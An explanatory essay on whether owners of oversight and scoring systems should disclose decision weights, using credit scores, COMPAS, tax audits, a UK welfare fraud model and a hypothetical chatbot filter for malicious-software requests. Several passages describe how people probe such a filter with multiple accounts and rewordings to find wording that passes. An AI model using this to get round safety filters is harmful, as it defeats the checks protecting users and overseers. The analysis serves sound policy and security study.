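# Disclosing the decision weights of AI oversight systems: when it builds trust and when it damages it

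## Decision weights, thresholds and the people who might see them

An oversight system is software that checks people, content or another AI system and flags, blocks or ranks whatever it finds risky. Banks score loan applicants this way, tax agencies pick returns for inspection, prisons estimate who will reoffend, and AI companies screen the messages users send to a chatbot. Many of these systems combine several pieces of evidence into one verdict, and the decision weights are the numbers that set how much each piece counts. People who lose a loan or an account because of a score often want to see those numbers. The organisations that run the systems often refuse, partly because they fear anyone who knows the weights can learn to evade the system. Whether publication makes people trust a system more, and whether it should, depends on what the owner publishes and who reads it.

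### How signals become a verdict

Take a filter that screens chatbot messages for requests to write malicious software. Three detectors read each message, and each returns a signal between 0 and 1. The first estimates how closely the text resembles known requests of this kind, the second looks for signs of disguise such as odd encodings, and the third compares the message with the account's earlier activity. The filter multiplies the signals by their weights (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), adds the products, and flags the message if the sum reaches a threshold of 0.6. A message with signals of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 gets

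0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.61

and a flag. Now move a little weight from the first detector to the second, so that the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The same message gets 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.56 and passes. Neither the message nor its sender has changed. Somebody settled on 0.5 instead of 0.4, perhaps by fitting the rule to past cases and perhaps in a meeting, and that choice decided the matter.

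The weights are only part of the aggregation rule, which also includes the signals, the way they are combined and the threshold. A weighted sum lets a low signal make up for a high one. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) call this property "compensatory" in *Ratings and rankings*, a statistical study of published indices. By contrast, a rule that flagged any message with a single signal above 0.85 would catch this one under either set of weights. In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights determines how far one signal must fall to cancel a rise in the other. With weights of 0.5 and 0.3, a fall of 0.03 in the first signal cancels a rise of 0.05 in the second. Anyone who knows the weights and the threshold can also work out that this message is only 0.01 above the threshold, which raises the worry about gaming (changing a signal without changing what it stands for).

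The filter can flag a harmless message, such as a student's question about how a famous computer virus spread (a false positive), or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

The meaning of an error rate depends on its denominator. Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90 of the harmful messages and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its false negative rate is 10 per cent and its false positive rate is 2 per cent. Yet 198 of its 288 flags, more than two thirds, are on harmless messages. The owner could truthfully publish the 2 per cent figure, but a user who had just received a flag would learn very little from it about the chance that the flag was right.

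### Decision weights and model parameters

In AI, the word "weights" has a second meaning, and debates about openness often confuse the two. Stanford HAI's *What are Weights?* uses the word for the numbers inside a neural network that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. The *Glossary* of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) has a similar definition. A clearer name for these numbers is model parameters. Training on many examples sets their values, and a large model has billions of them. Nobody can read a decision rule off such a list as they could from decision weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

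Each detector in the filter may be a neural network with its own parameters. The decision weights apply to the detectors' outputs, so publishing them does not reveal the detectors, and releasing a detector's parameters does not reveal the threshold. NTIA's *Background* explains that once a developer releases model parameters, others can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. By contrast, an owner can change decision weights overnight, although people will still know what they have learned about the signals. The distinction is less clear when a single network takes in the message and returns one score, because such a system has parameters and a threshold but no short list of decision weights to publish.

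### Why a weight does not measure importance

Correct decision weights can still mislead readers about how much each detector matters. Given the list 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, most readers will conclude that the first detector matters most and the third least, which may be wrong.

Units of measurement cause part of the trouble. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, demonstrates this with 1985 survey data on the wages of 534 people. Ignoring signs, the model gives a weight of 0.117 to not belonging to a union and 0.031 to each year of age, so union membership looks nearly four times as important. But membership can only be 0 or 1, while the ages run from 18 to 64. Multiplying each weight by its signal's standard deviation, which measures how much the signal typically varies, reverses the order, giving about 0.05 for union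 membership and 0.36 for age. Putting every signal on a scale from 0 to 1, as the filter does, only partly solves the problem, because a detector that nearly always returns a value between 0.1 and 0.2 will change few verdicts, whatever its weight.

Correlation between signals is harder to deal with. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a university dean who gives a weight of one third each to publications, teaching and administrative work. They measure the influence of a signal by its squared correlation with the final score, which runs from 0 to 1. If publications vary far more across the staff than the other two signals (a variance of 7 against 1), their influence is 0.778 and that of the others 0.016 each. Suppose the dean corrects for this by giving all three the same variance. Teaching and administration may still tend to go together, and if the correlation between them is ρ, the influences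 become

publications: 1 / (3 + 2ρ)

teaching, and likewise administration: (1 + ρ)² / (3 + 2ρ)

With ρ = 0.7, the values are 0.227 for publications and 0.657 each for teaching and administration. Although the formula gives all three equal weights, teaching counts almost three times as much as publications, because the score in effect counts twice whatever teaching and administration have in common.

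The same arithmetic applies to the filter, whose three signals have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the signals have equal variance and no correlation, the third detector has an influence of 0.11. If the second and third detectors correlate at 0.7, the third's influence rises to 0.36, close to the second's 0.42, even though the weights haven't changed. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, and found that stated weights hardly ever matched actual influence.

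Beauducel and Kock (2026), in *Purely analytic composites*, propose a fix. They simulated five signals and gave two of them double weight, so that those two should have had four times the influence of the rest. The ratio held when all the signals correlated with one another about equally, but not when the correlations varied widely. Multiplying the intended weights by the inverse of the correlation matrix (the table of correlations between every pair of signals) restored the ratio exactly. This fix complicates disclosure, because the owner now has two sets of numbers, the intended importance and the multipliers that the software applies, and has to state which set is being disclosed. Some multipliers may have to be negative, since Paruolo and colleagues found that non-negative weights often cannot produce the stated importance. A negative multiplier could make a risk score fall when a warning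 signal rises, which would be awkward to explain to the person being scored.

When software learns the weights from data, correlation also makes them unstable. In the wage data, age and years of experience rise together. When scikit-learn refitted the model on different parts of the sample, the weight on age was negative whenever the weight on experience was positive, and vice versa. An owner who published the weights from one of those fits would be publishing values that depended largely on which part of the sample was used.

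A published weight shows how far a score would move if one signal changed and the others stayed fixed. That may be exactly what someone contesting a flag wants to know. But finding out what drives flags across thousands of messages requires either knowing how the signals vary and overlap or measuring their influence directly.

### What an owner can disclose

Weights are one item among several, and each item leaves a different gap.

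| Item | In the filter | What the reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | What the three detectors look for, or their readings for one message | How much each one counts |
| Weights | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | Whether the detectors work, and how far they overlap |
| Threshold | 0.6 | How many mistakes the filter makes at that line |
| Error rates | 2 per cent false positives, 10 per cent false negatives | The ground for any particular flag |
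| Source code | The program that runs the detectors and adds up the score | The detectors' learned parameters, and the data |
| Training data | The labelled messages from which the detectors learned | The rule that came out of them |
| Reason for one decision | "Text resembles known requests for malicious software" | How the filter treats everyone else |

In *Algorithmic Transparency Playbook*, a guide for organisations, Bell, Stoyanovich and Nov (2023) distinguish global transparency, about how a system works overall, from local transparency, about how it treated one case. The reason codes that lenders must give rejected applicants are local; their example is "too many recently opened bank accounts with balances". They are unenthusiastic about disclosing source code, which most people cannot read and which may be useless without the data and systems around it. They think the easiest first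 step is to tell people that an algorithm is being used and what its inputs are.

Owners already make quite different choices about what to disclose. For *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications*, Veale (2017) interviewed 27 people who worked on machine learning for public bodies in five countries. He notes that the British and Dutch prison systems publish the weights of their reoffending scores, much as the German credit bureau SCHUFA publishes a points table. Durham Police, an English force, used a random forest, which combines many decision trees and so has no single list of weights. It presented figures for the importance of each variable instead. One tax agency would name the areas in which it modelled fraud but kept the weights back, for fear that "their usefulness might diminish".

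### Who wants to know, and why

Bell and colleagues identify five groups with a stake in transparency: the practitioners who build a system, their managers, the people it affects, the staff who use it, and regulators, including auditors. Builders and managers usually have the weights already, so the argument is about whether to disclose them to the other three groups.

Decision subjects are the people whom a system scores, or whose content it checks. They need information to find a wrong entry, contest a verdict, or do better next time. Operators, such as caseworkers, moderators and judges, use the output to make decisions. They need to know when to overrule it, and may have to defend the result. An analyst at a tax agency told Veale that transparency was useful when a decision had to be explained to a taxpayer or went to a tribunal. Yet the same agency withheld individual risk indicators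 even from its own inspectors, in case they based their investigations on them.

Auditors test whether a system does what its owner claims. The weights alone are weak evidence of that, so auditors will also want test cases, outcome data and a way to run the detectors. Regulators check the system against the law and can order changes, so they need enough detail to tell whether a forbidden signal, or a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for one, is determining the scores. The public, mostly through journalists and researchers, has to settle the more basic question of whether anyone should score people on these grounds at all.

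An owner does not have to give these audiences the same access. NTIA describes arrangements that let vetted researchers, but not the general public, see model parameters, and an owner could do the same with decision weights. But every decision subject can also see anything disclosed to the public, including the subjects the system is meant to catch.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Pollsters treat trust as an attitude that people report when asked. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill cites a 2007 British poll in which 90 per cent of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. Reliance is what people do, and it can differ from the attitude they report. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill observed that people who say they are mistrustful still drink tap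 water and call the police. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), a review of the field, allows for "reliance without trust". A chatbot user with no other provider is a fair example. O'Neill grants that when people have no choice, their behaviour is poor evidence of trust or mistrust.

People can trust a system and rely on it whether or not it deserves that trust. Trust is warranted when a person relies on a system as much as its actual performance justifies, and does so because of that performance. A person can also rely on a system to the right degree by luck, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) accepts that trust can be appropriate without being warranted. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) provides a test for warranted trust, which starts by stating what the system is supposed to do. If a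 change in the system's ability to do that would not change the person's trust, the trust is unwarranted.

Publishing the weights alone does badly on this test. If the filter's first detector were replaced with a random-number generator and the weights stayed the same, a user whose confidence rests on having seen 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would feel as confident as before, while one who follows the error rates would notice within days. *Trust in AI* (2022) draws a stronger conclusion from similar considerations, that seeing inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that testing its behaviour is both. The example of the broken detector supports the claim that seeing inside is not sufficient. The claim that it is not necessary is harder to accept for someone contesting a single flag, since she cannot learn from an average error rate whether her own case is one of the errors.

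O'Neill distinguishes trust, which other people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which an institution has or lacks. She breaks trustworthiness down into honesty, competence and reliability. In O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), she argues that the aim should be "well placed trust and well placed mistrust", and that it would be foolish to aim simply for more trust. For example, the clients of Bernie Madoff, who ran a fraud worth billions for almost two decades, did not need to trust him more.

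Disclosure does damage when it lowers trust in a filter that works, perhaps because readers misjudge what a weight of 0.2 means, or when it raises trust in a filter that doesn't work. Suppose instead that disclosure reveals that the filter's third detector does little except penalise new accounts, or that harmless messages in Bengali draw ten times as many flags as harmless messages in English. Users will be right to trust the filter less, and a survey showing that drop in trust would be evidence that disclosure had succeeded.

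O'Neill doubts that transparency does much to build the right kind of trust. One of her arguments, made in 2002, is that reported distrust had grown in the same years that openness advanced. This is weak, because it shows only that the two happened together and relies on polls whose value she disputes in the same lectures. Her better argument is that people can place trust well only if they have information "whose accuracy they can check and assess for themselves", and a flood of published material may not meet that standard at all. Publishing the three weights only partly meets it. A user who also has her signals and the threshold can redo the sum and confirm the 0.61, but she cannot tell whether 0.9 was a fair reading of what she wrote. An auditor who can run the first detector on a thousand similar messages can judge whether that reading was fair.

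## The case for publishing the weights

*The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) uses American credit scores to argue for open scoring rules. It divides scoring into four stages: gathering data, turning the data into a score, passing the score on, and using it to make a decision. The weights are part of the second stage, and Citron and Pasquale think the calculation there should "ideally" be public. They accept that some trade secrets may merit a closed review by experts instead, but they want the default to shift from secrecy towards "the expectation that people deserve to know how they are rated and ranked". An owner who wanted to keep the weights secret would then have to produce evidence that publishing them does harm.

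### Contesting a score

American law lets people inspect their credit records and dispute wrong entries. It also entitles them to a list of four key factors behind a score, but not to know how much each factor counted. As Citron and Pasquale point out, factors such as "too many revolving accounts" are common even among people with high scores, so the list gives a rejected applicant little basis for disputing the score. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which 29 per cent of consumers had scores at least 50 points apart at the three credit bureaus. Unless the bureaus were measuring different things, some of those scores were wrong, but a consumer who sees only the scores cannot tell which one to dispute.

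The American justice system uses a commercial score called COMPAS in bail and parole decisions. The score relies on more than 130 pieces of information, which staff enter by hand. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) considers what happens if staff get 1 per cent of the entries wrong. If the mistakes fall at random, about 73 per cent of surveys will contain at least one (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A prisoner has to see his entries to find a mistake, and he needs the weights to show that it changed the result. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who assumes that the score covers it will take a serious charge too lightly.

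An alternative to publishing the weights is to give people a good explanation of each decision. Citron and Pasquale propose software that lets people try out changes to their own record. For example, a woman with an overdue bill could take an expensive payday loan now, or earn the money by working overtime and pay a little later. The loan may be worth taking if the delay would lower her score by 100 points, but not if it would lower it by five. Rudin finds explanations such as "with $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified" less useful, because they don't help a judge or loan officer who knows something missing from the database decide how far it should move the score. She thinks people need the rule itself for that.

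Digital-rights campaigners also argue for earlier disclosure. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that people can demand details of how the credit bureau SCHUFA weights its criteria only after a score has noticeably affected a contract. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), a commentary for the website netzpolitik.org, welcomes the court's new presumption that a score caused a refusal if the refusal came soon after SCHUFA sent the score. But she objects that a right to information has become a tool for limiting damage after the event. She argues that citizens should be able to question a scoring system before it shuts them out of a loan or a flat.

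### Value choices

People may object to a weight even if it is accurate. Citron and Pasquale describe a credit card company that marked customers down for using their cards to pay for marriage counselling. Even if couples in counselling do default more often, many people would say that a lender should not penalise them for it, but they can object only if they know that the weight exists. An earlier article, *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008), made a similar complaint about government software. It argued that programmers inevitably alter legal rules when they turn them into code, and that neither voters nor courts can review the changes.

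Choosing the threshold is also a value judgment. The chatbot filter described earlier wrongly flagged 198 harmless messages while catching 90 harmful ones. Data can show how those numbers would change at a threshold of 0.7, but not how many students with innocent questions it is acceptable to block to stop one request for malicious software.

Published weights can reveal an owner's priorities better than source code does. When Twitter released the code of its recommendation system in March 2023, it separately published the weights that the system gave to likes, replies, retweets and other reactions. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, judged these weights the most important part of the release and argued that such information is an essential part of transparency. He could tell from them that clicking "not interested" counted heavily and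 that the formula apparently left out how long a user paused over a post. He welcomed that omission because people linger over trash that they would never share.

### Rules short enough to read

Publishing weights achieves little if there are thousands of them. Rudin therefore wants owners to use simpler models, at least where the stakes are high. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to understand. COMPAS appears from its documentation to be secret but not too complicated. Developers often build a simpler model that imitates a complicated one and offer it as an explanation. Rudin objects that if the two agree in 90 per cent of cases, the explanation is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person reading it does not know whether it is wrong in her case.

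A model can instead be small enough to publish whole. One method that Rudin describes, called CORELS, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy that the designer will give up to have one rule fewer. With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. These rules had about the same rates of true and false positives as COMPAS, with its 130 factors.

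Another of Rudin's examples is a points table for predicting the risk of arrest within three years of release. It has five items, each worth one point or minus one. Someone with no points for earlier arrests has a predicted risk of 50 per cent if released at 20, 26.9 per cent at 30 and 11.9 per cent at 45. A defence lawyer can read this off the table and ask the court why her client's youth should count for so much.

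Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. Her claim is strongest for data whose variables already mean something, such as ages and numbers of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data. She suggests that the law might forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require the seller to report how accurate a readable model would be. She concedes that a mandate applied too broadly could drive companies away, since few customers would pay each time they used a model made up of three published rules. She suggests paying developers a lump sum instead.

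### Designers with readers, and people who know the rules

Rudin argues that secrecy lets companies profit from needlessly complicated models without much reason to be careful. A company that sells a risk score, for example, loses nothing when a typing mistake keeps someone in prison. Her other example is BreezoMeter, whose secret model rated the air "good" during the California wildfires of 2018, while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could see that the rating was wrong but not why. Software offers a precedent for disclosure. In *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, Park and Park (2026) quote the security expert Bruce Schneier's recollection that companies used to deny that their products had bugs, and did not bother to fix them, until researchers began routinely publishing the bugs.

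The data scientist who blogs as mathbabe expects publication to also improve the behaviour of the people being scored. In *Let them game the model* (2012), she discusses a formula that rated New York teachers and counted towards tenure. Officials feared that teachers who knew the formula would game it. She replied that teachers should have to teach better to raise their scores, and that if they could raise them some other way, the formula was already measuring the wrong thing. Publication would make the fault more obvious and give the modellers more reason to correct it. She also discusses credit scores, where she suggests the worst that could happen is that people learn they must pay their bills on time.

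Citron and Pasquale complain that borrowers cannot currently find out even whether using 15 per cent of their credit limit is better than using 25 per cent. They contrast this with Canada's immigration service, which lets would-be residents test how many points they would gain by learning French or taking a graduate degree. They concede that if four credit accounts were known to be the ideal number, the people most desperate for a loan might be the most likely to game the system by arranging to have four. But they think most credit signals cost far more to fake than the web links people create to fool search engines.

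Alexandra Sinclair, of the British organisation Public Law Project, accuses government departments of citing gaming as a blanket excuse. People cannot game a factor they cannot change, such as their height, and they will struggle to game one that officials check independently, such as exam grades. The Home Office faced allegations that its visa-screening tool used nationality. Sinclair argues that publishing that factor would have given applicants nothing to manipulate and would have let the public debate whether the tool should use it. However, she only partly supports full publication, because she accepts that owners can reduce the risk of gaming by naming the factors and withholding the exact weights.

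### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Supporters of publication also doubt that secrecy stops the people it is aimed at. A student whose question about a computer virus draws a flag sees one verdict and probably gives up. Someone determined to get malicious software out of the chatbot can open ten accounts, reword the request and note which versions pass. She may never recover the weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but she only needs a wording that passes. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains that secrecy is most useful against a first attack and much less useful when attackers can probe a defence easily and repeatedly. A message filter is easy to probe this way, but a parole score is not, because a prisoner cannot repeatedly request new scores. Citron and Pasquale themselves say that working out a credit score from outside would be expensive and unreliable.

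Security specialists have long distrusted secret designs. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which required that the enemy be able to steal the system "without causing trouble". *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines the modern version as the rule that a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of key, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an enemy who knows the whole method still cannot try them all. If a key leaks, the users can choose another, whereas a leaked secret design may need replacing altogether.

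Kerckhoffs's rule requires a cipher to stay secure even if its design is published, but it does not require anyone to publish the design. The argument for publishing is that outsiders will find the flaws. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, point to the American standards agency NIST, which chooses ciphers through open competitions that require entrants to describe their designs in full. They grant that hiding a well-built system may make it somewhat harder to attack, but they warn against relying on secrecy.

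Park and Park make this argument mathematically. In their model, hackers choose between an open system, which costs nothing to examine, and a closed one, which costs k. A hacker chooses the closed system only if its expected gain exceeds the open system's by more than k. Criminals tend to gain more from a flaw than researchers who report it, so they are more likely to accept that cost. A flaw found in a closed system is therefore more likely to have been found by a criminal than one found in an open system. The proof assumes that criminals and researchers are equally skilled, and openness helps only if the owner can repair what researchers report. The second condition is reasonable for a detector that misses a certain encoding, but less so for a filter that treats an account's age as a sign of honesty, because no repair will stop a patient criminal from letting an account grow old.

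The usual reply to Kerckhoffs's principle is that a scoring rule has no key. Once an owner has published the signals, the weights and the threshold, an opponent has nothing left to guess. The weights would also make a poor key if the owner kept them secret. Three positive weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1 allow only 36 combinations, the same combination applies to every user, and each verdict reveals a little about it. The owner cannot change the weights freely either, because most of the 36 combinations would make the filter worse. Hall and colleagues favour transparency but accept the main point of the reply. They know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful at its job because people know how it works. They still argue that outsiders who cannot see what a system measures will understand it very incompletely.

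The reply is persuasive about signals that people can easily change without changing anything that matters, such as the wording of a message, but much less so about a points table based on age and criminal record. An owner can also add something like a key to a published rule by making part of the checking unpredictable. When a reader of her blog objected that no teacher would hand out the exam questions in advance, mathbabe suggested that bank regulators publish their method but keep randomly changing the portfolios on which they test banks. The owner of the chatbot filter could publish the whole rule and send a random 2 per cent of the messages that pass to a human reviewer. If someone learned to get past the filter and sent 50 harmful requests, there would be a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) that a reviewer would see at least one, though the chatbot might have answered all 50 by then.

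### What the case takes for granted

The argument about contesting scores depends on people, or lawyers and campaigners acting for them, using the weights to find errors they would otherwise miss. It would be much weaker if most readers misunderstood the weights, or if nearly all the errors were in the data. Rudin's argument holds only if a readable model is about as accurate as the complicated one. She makes that claim mainly for data with meaningful variables, whereas the filter's detectors read raw text.

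The claim that publishing the weights will make designers more careful assumes that someone competent will read them and that owners will act on complaints. Hall and colleagues report that open-source software, similarly, is safer only if people study the code and developers fix bugs promptly.

How much the risk of gaming weakens the case for publication depends on how much attackers would learn from the weights beyond what they could learn by probing, and on how often a better score reflects a real improvement. Swire finds that advocates of open software also assume that disclosure will spread good defences to other users. That may be true of a program that thousands of companies run, but a bank's competitors have little use for a correction to its private scoring rule.

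The published weights must also be the ones in use. Narayanan notes that platforms often adjust their weights, and Twitter had already changed its table once by the time he wrote about it.

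## The case for keeping the weights secret

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores income tax returns with a formula called DIF. According to its staff manual (IRS, 2006), a higher score generally means greater "audit potential". Taxpayers cannot see the formula or their own scores. The agency's lawyers say in an e-mail about evidence in a lawsuit, *Scores Used to Flag Returns for Audit Not Subject to Disclosure* (IRS, 2019), that they would withhold a score because tax law does not require them to disclose the standards for choosing returns to audit.

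Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) provide most of the arguments for this kind of secrecy in *The Algorithm Game*, although they do not advocate it. They treat hiding a formula as one of several options its owner has, and they think gaming can support people's autonomy by giving them some control over how others judge them. But they also describe the drawbacks of gaming in detail.

### Signals that stop working

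A score relies on proxies because its owner cannot observe what matters, such as whether a driver is carrying drugs. Bambauer and Zarsky describe guidelines that told American police what to look for on major highways. A key ring with only one key suggested a borrowed or rented car, fast-food bags suggested a driver who had not stopped to rest, and an air freshener suggested someone nervous about smells. A drug ring that learns these signs can avoid them and carry the same drugs, while police go on stopping innocent drivers who show them. Bambauer and Zarsky warn that, in the extreme, a score may measure people's willingness to game it "and almost nothing else".

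A contractor who was developing predictive policing software told Veale about criminal gangs that might send nine "guinea pigs" through an application process to find a way for a tenth person to get a passport. A gang can try this even when the weights are secret, but each failed attempt takes effort and gives officials a chance to notice. Publishing the weights would let the gang skip those nine attempts. Secrecy helps less with the chatbot filter, which is easy to probe anyway.

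### People who learn that they are safe

Publishing the weights can do harm even if nobody changes the signals the system weighs. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, doubt most claims about gaming, but they describe an argument about tax by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt. If the IRS concentrates its audits on people who meet certain criteria, and the criteria become public, everyone else learns that they can cheat with little risk.

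This partly answers Sinclair's point that people cannot game a factor they cannot change. A landlord may be unable to stop being a landlord, but if he learns that rental income adds almost nothing to his score, he can invent repair bills. The argument also gives the IRS a reason to withhold a taxpayer's own score, since someone who knew his score was low could judge how much more he could cheat before an audit became likely. However, the argument applies only to systems that inspect a fraction of the people they score. A parole board decides every case, so a low score doesn't let a prisoner avoid review. Even a tax agency can reduce the problem by auditing some returns at random.

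### Who pays for gaming

Bambauer and Zarsky argue that people who do not game a system subsidise those who do. The chatbot filter described earlier flagged 90 harmful messages and 198 harmless ones. Suppose that publishing the weights lets the senders of 40 harmful messages reword them and get through. The share of flags that fall on harmless messages rises from 69 to 80 per cent, although innocent users have done nothing different. If the owner lowers the threshold to catch the 40 again, the filter will also flag more harmless messages. If the false positive rate rose from 2 to 5 per cent, it would flag 495 harmless messages instead of 198. Lenders, similarly, tighten credit for everyone when their scores become less accurate.

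Gaming also takes time, money and sometimes a willingness to be dishonest, so it tends to favour richer and better-educated people. A borrower who reads the trade press may learn to buy alcohol with cash to keep it off her card record. Someone with the same habits who hasn't heard of the trick, or who thinks it dishonest, will get a worse score.

This part of the argument can also count against secrecy. Bambauer and Zarsky point out that big smuggling operations already know more than innocent travellers about where the police stop cars. A secret rule gives an advantage to people with the resources to work it out, and publishing it would reduce that advantage.

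### The cost of starting again

After a leak, changing the weights is seldom enough, and a serious repair usually requires new signals or data. Bambauer and Zarsky list the options: collecting more data, making the model more complicated, changing it often, or relying on things people cannot easily change, such as their occupation or postcode. They doubt that any of these would restore the accuracy the formula would have had without gaming. Some repairs also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Giving more weight to postcodes can shift errors onto people in poor neighbourhoods, and frequent changes favour whoever has the resources to keep working out the new rules.

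A forced redesign can improve a system. Some people clipped their Fitbit step counters to their dogs to earn credit for exercise. The makers of such devices responded by improving the sensors, which also made them less likely to overcount an honest user's steps. The burden of redesign is a more convincing argument for secrecy when the owner has no better signal to turn to.

### Competitors

Companies also want secrecy to protect their research from rivals. A lender may spend years finding out which facts predict default, and a rival could copy the resulting points table in an afternoon. The argument is that nobody will pay for the research if rivals can do that. Cofone and Strandburg report that credit card companies use this argument alongside the one about gaming. They also describe how four large insurers, including AIG and State Farm, kept their scoring models from an American consumer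 group by claiming they were trade secrets.

The argument is strongest for short rules like those Rudin wants companies to publish, because a rival could use them at once. But a rival who copied the chatbot filter's weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would gain very little without the detectors. Cofone and Strandburg add that the argument is doubtful when a company has other large advantages over its rivals, such as entering the market first.

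Public bodies seldom have competitors, and Veale's interviewees did not raise trade secrets as an issue. Many of their organisations had built their own systems, or had paid consultants for their time and kept the rights to the work.

### What readers do with a list of weights

Some owners hide the weights even from their own staff, as the tax agency did when it kept risk indicators from its inspectors. Inspectors who read that late filing has a heavy weight may feel that they understand the model and start looking for late filers, regardless of the model's actual results. The fraud they find then becomes data for the next version of the model. A police modeller described a similar loop to Veale. The modeller's force had very few reports of human trafficking until a tip-off led officers to investigate car washes. After that, the model predicted trafficking only at car washes.

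The British Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to pick out suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, a welfare benefit. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the staff who review these requests do not see a risk rating or know that the model chose the case. The department mixes in some randomly chosen requests as a further guard against bias.

The public, too, could make the inspector's mistake of trusting a system because a short list of numbers seems to explain it. The worry is reasonable, but an owner could also deal with it by publishing error rates next to the weights.

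People may also change their behaviour to suit a formula. Bambauer and Zarsky imagine that if lenders and insurers tracked people's locations, customers would leave their phones at home when they visited a casino or a discount store. The credit card company that marked customers down for marriage counselling is a harder case, because a couple who know about that weight can complain, but they may also decide not to get help. Secrecy does not remove this pressure, because people who know only that somebody is scoring their purchases may avoid purchases that have no weight.

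### Secret from the public, open to inspectors

These arguments mostly concern people who might evade or copy a system, and a regulator has no reason to do either. The IRS hides DIF from taxpayers, but TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector for tax administration, has audited how the agency selects returns, with an emphasis on DIF. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* criticizes the DWP for refusing to give details of its fraud model despite many freedom of information requests. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending for Parliament, still reported on the model. One of the tax agencies in Veale's interviews kept its weights from the public but explained the logic of its models to colleagues, and found that this got "better buy-in".

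Cofone and Strandburg quote an FBI official who argued that even discussing the bureau's phone-tracking equipment in court would help criminals and foreign powers defeat it. The main reason to keep weights from inspectors as well as the public is that any inspector could leak them. But so could the owner's programmers, whom the owner has to trust anyway.

### When the owner has something to hide

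Cofone and Strandburg object that an institution whose system makes mistakes or discriminates has a motive to claim that disclosure would let people game it, whether or not that risk is real. They also point out that weak proxies are both easy to game and embarrassing to reveal, so an institution's warning about gaming can be accurate even when it is used as an excuse.

In February 2024 the DWP analysed whether its model treated groups differently. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes the version the department later released under freedom of information law. That version showed disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but redactions hid which age groups and nationalities fared worse. Officials said the redactions were to stop people gaming the system. According to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias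 in its automated systems says committee*, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias after a critical report from a parliamentary committee.

The analysis the department published in July 2025 gave results by age group and compared British with other claimants. The model was more likely to refer foreign nationals to a caseworker, but those referrals were no more likely to end in a rejection. For some age groups it made more referrals and was right less often. The department said it would retrain the model. A fraudster choosing among stolen identities might find this information somewhat useful. But the department published it and kept using the model, so it is hard to believe the earlier redactions were essential.

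An owner who sincerely fears gaming should be able to name the signal that people would change, estimate how hard it would be for them to change it, and explain why the change would not be a real improvement. Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming also require that people have not already guessed how the signal counts and that they can change enough signals to alter the verdict. A lender that refused to disclose that it considers income would fail nearly all of these tests, because applicants already expect it to, cannot easily raise their incomes, and would be safer borrowers if they did.

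The owner should also have a reason for each item it withholds, because a good argument for hiding the weights may not justify hiding the factors or the error rates. Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus already follow the compromise that Sinclair accepts, naming the factors but not the exact weights.

Some of the evidence could be numerical. The owner of the chatbot filter could give the weights to one team of testers but not to another, and compare how many harmful requests each team gets through. An agency that checks a random sample can also track how much better its model performs than random selection. The DWP reports that its model identifies fraud risk about three times as effectively as random selection. If that figure fell sharply after a leak, the department would have some evidence of gaming, though fraudsters change their methods for other reasons too.

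Veale found that most of his interviewees' fears of gaming did not come from experience with working systems. He also thought the evidence on gaming of such systems was poor. The fears may still be reasonable, since an agency that has always kept its weights secret has had no chance to see whether publishing them would lead to gaming.

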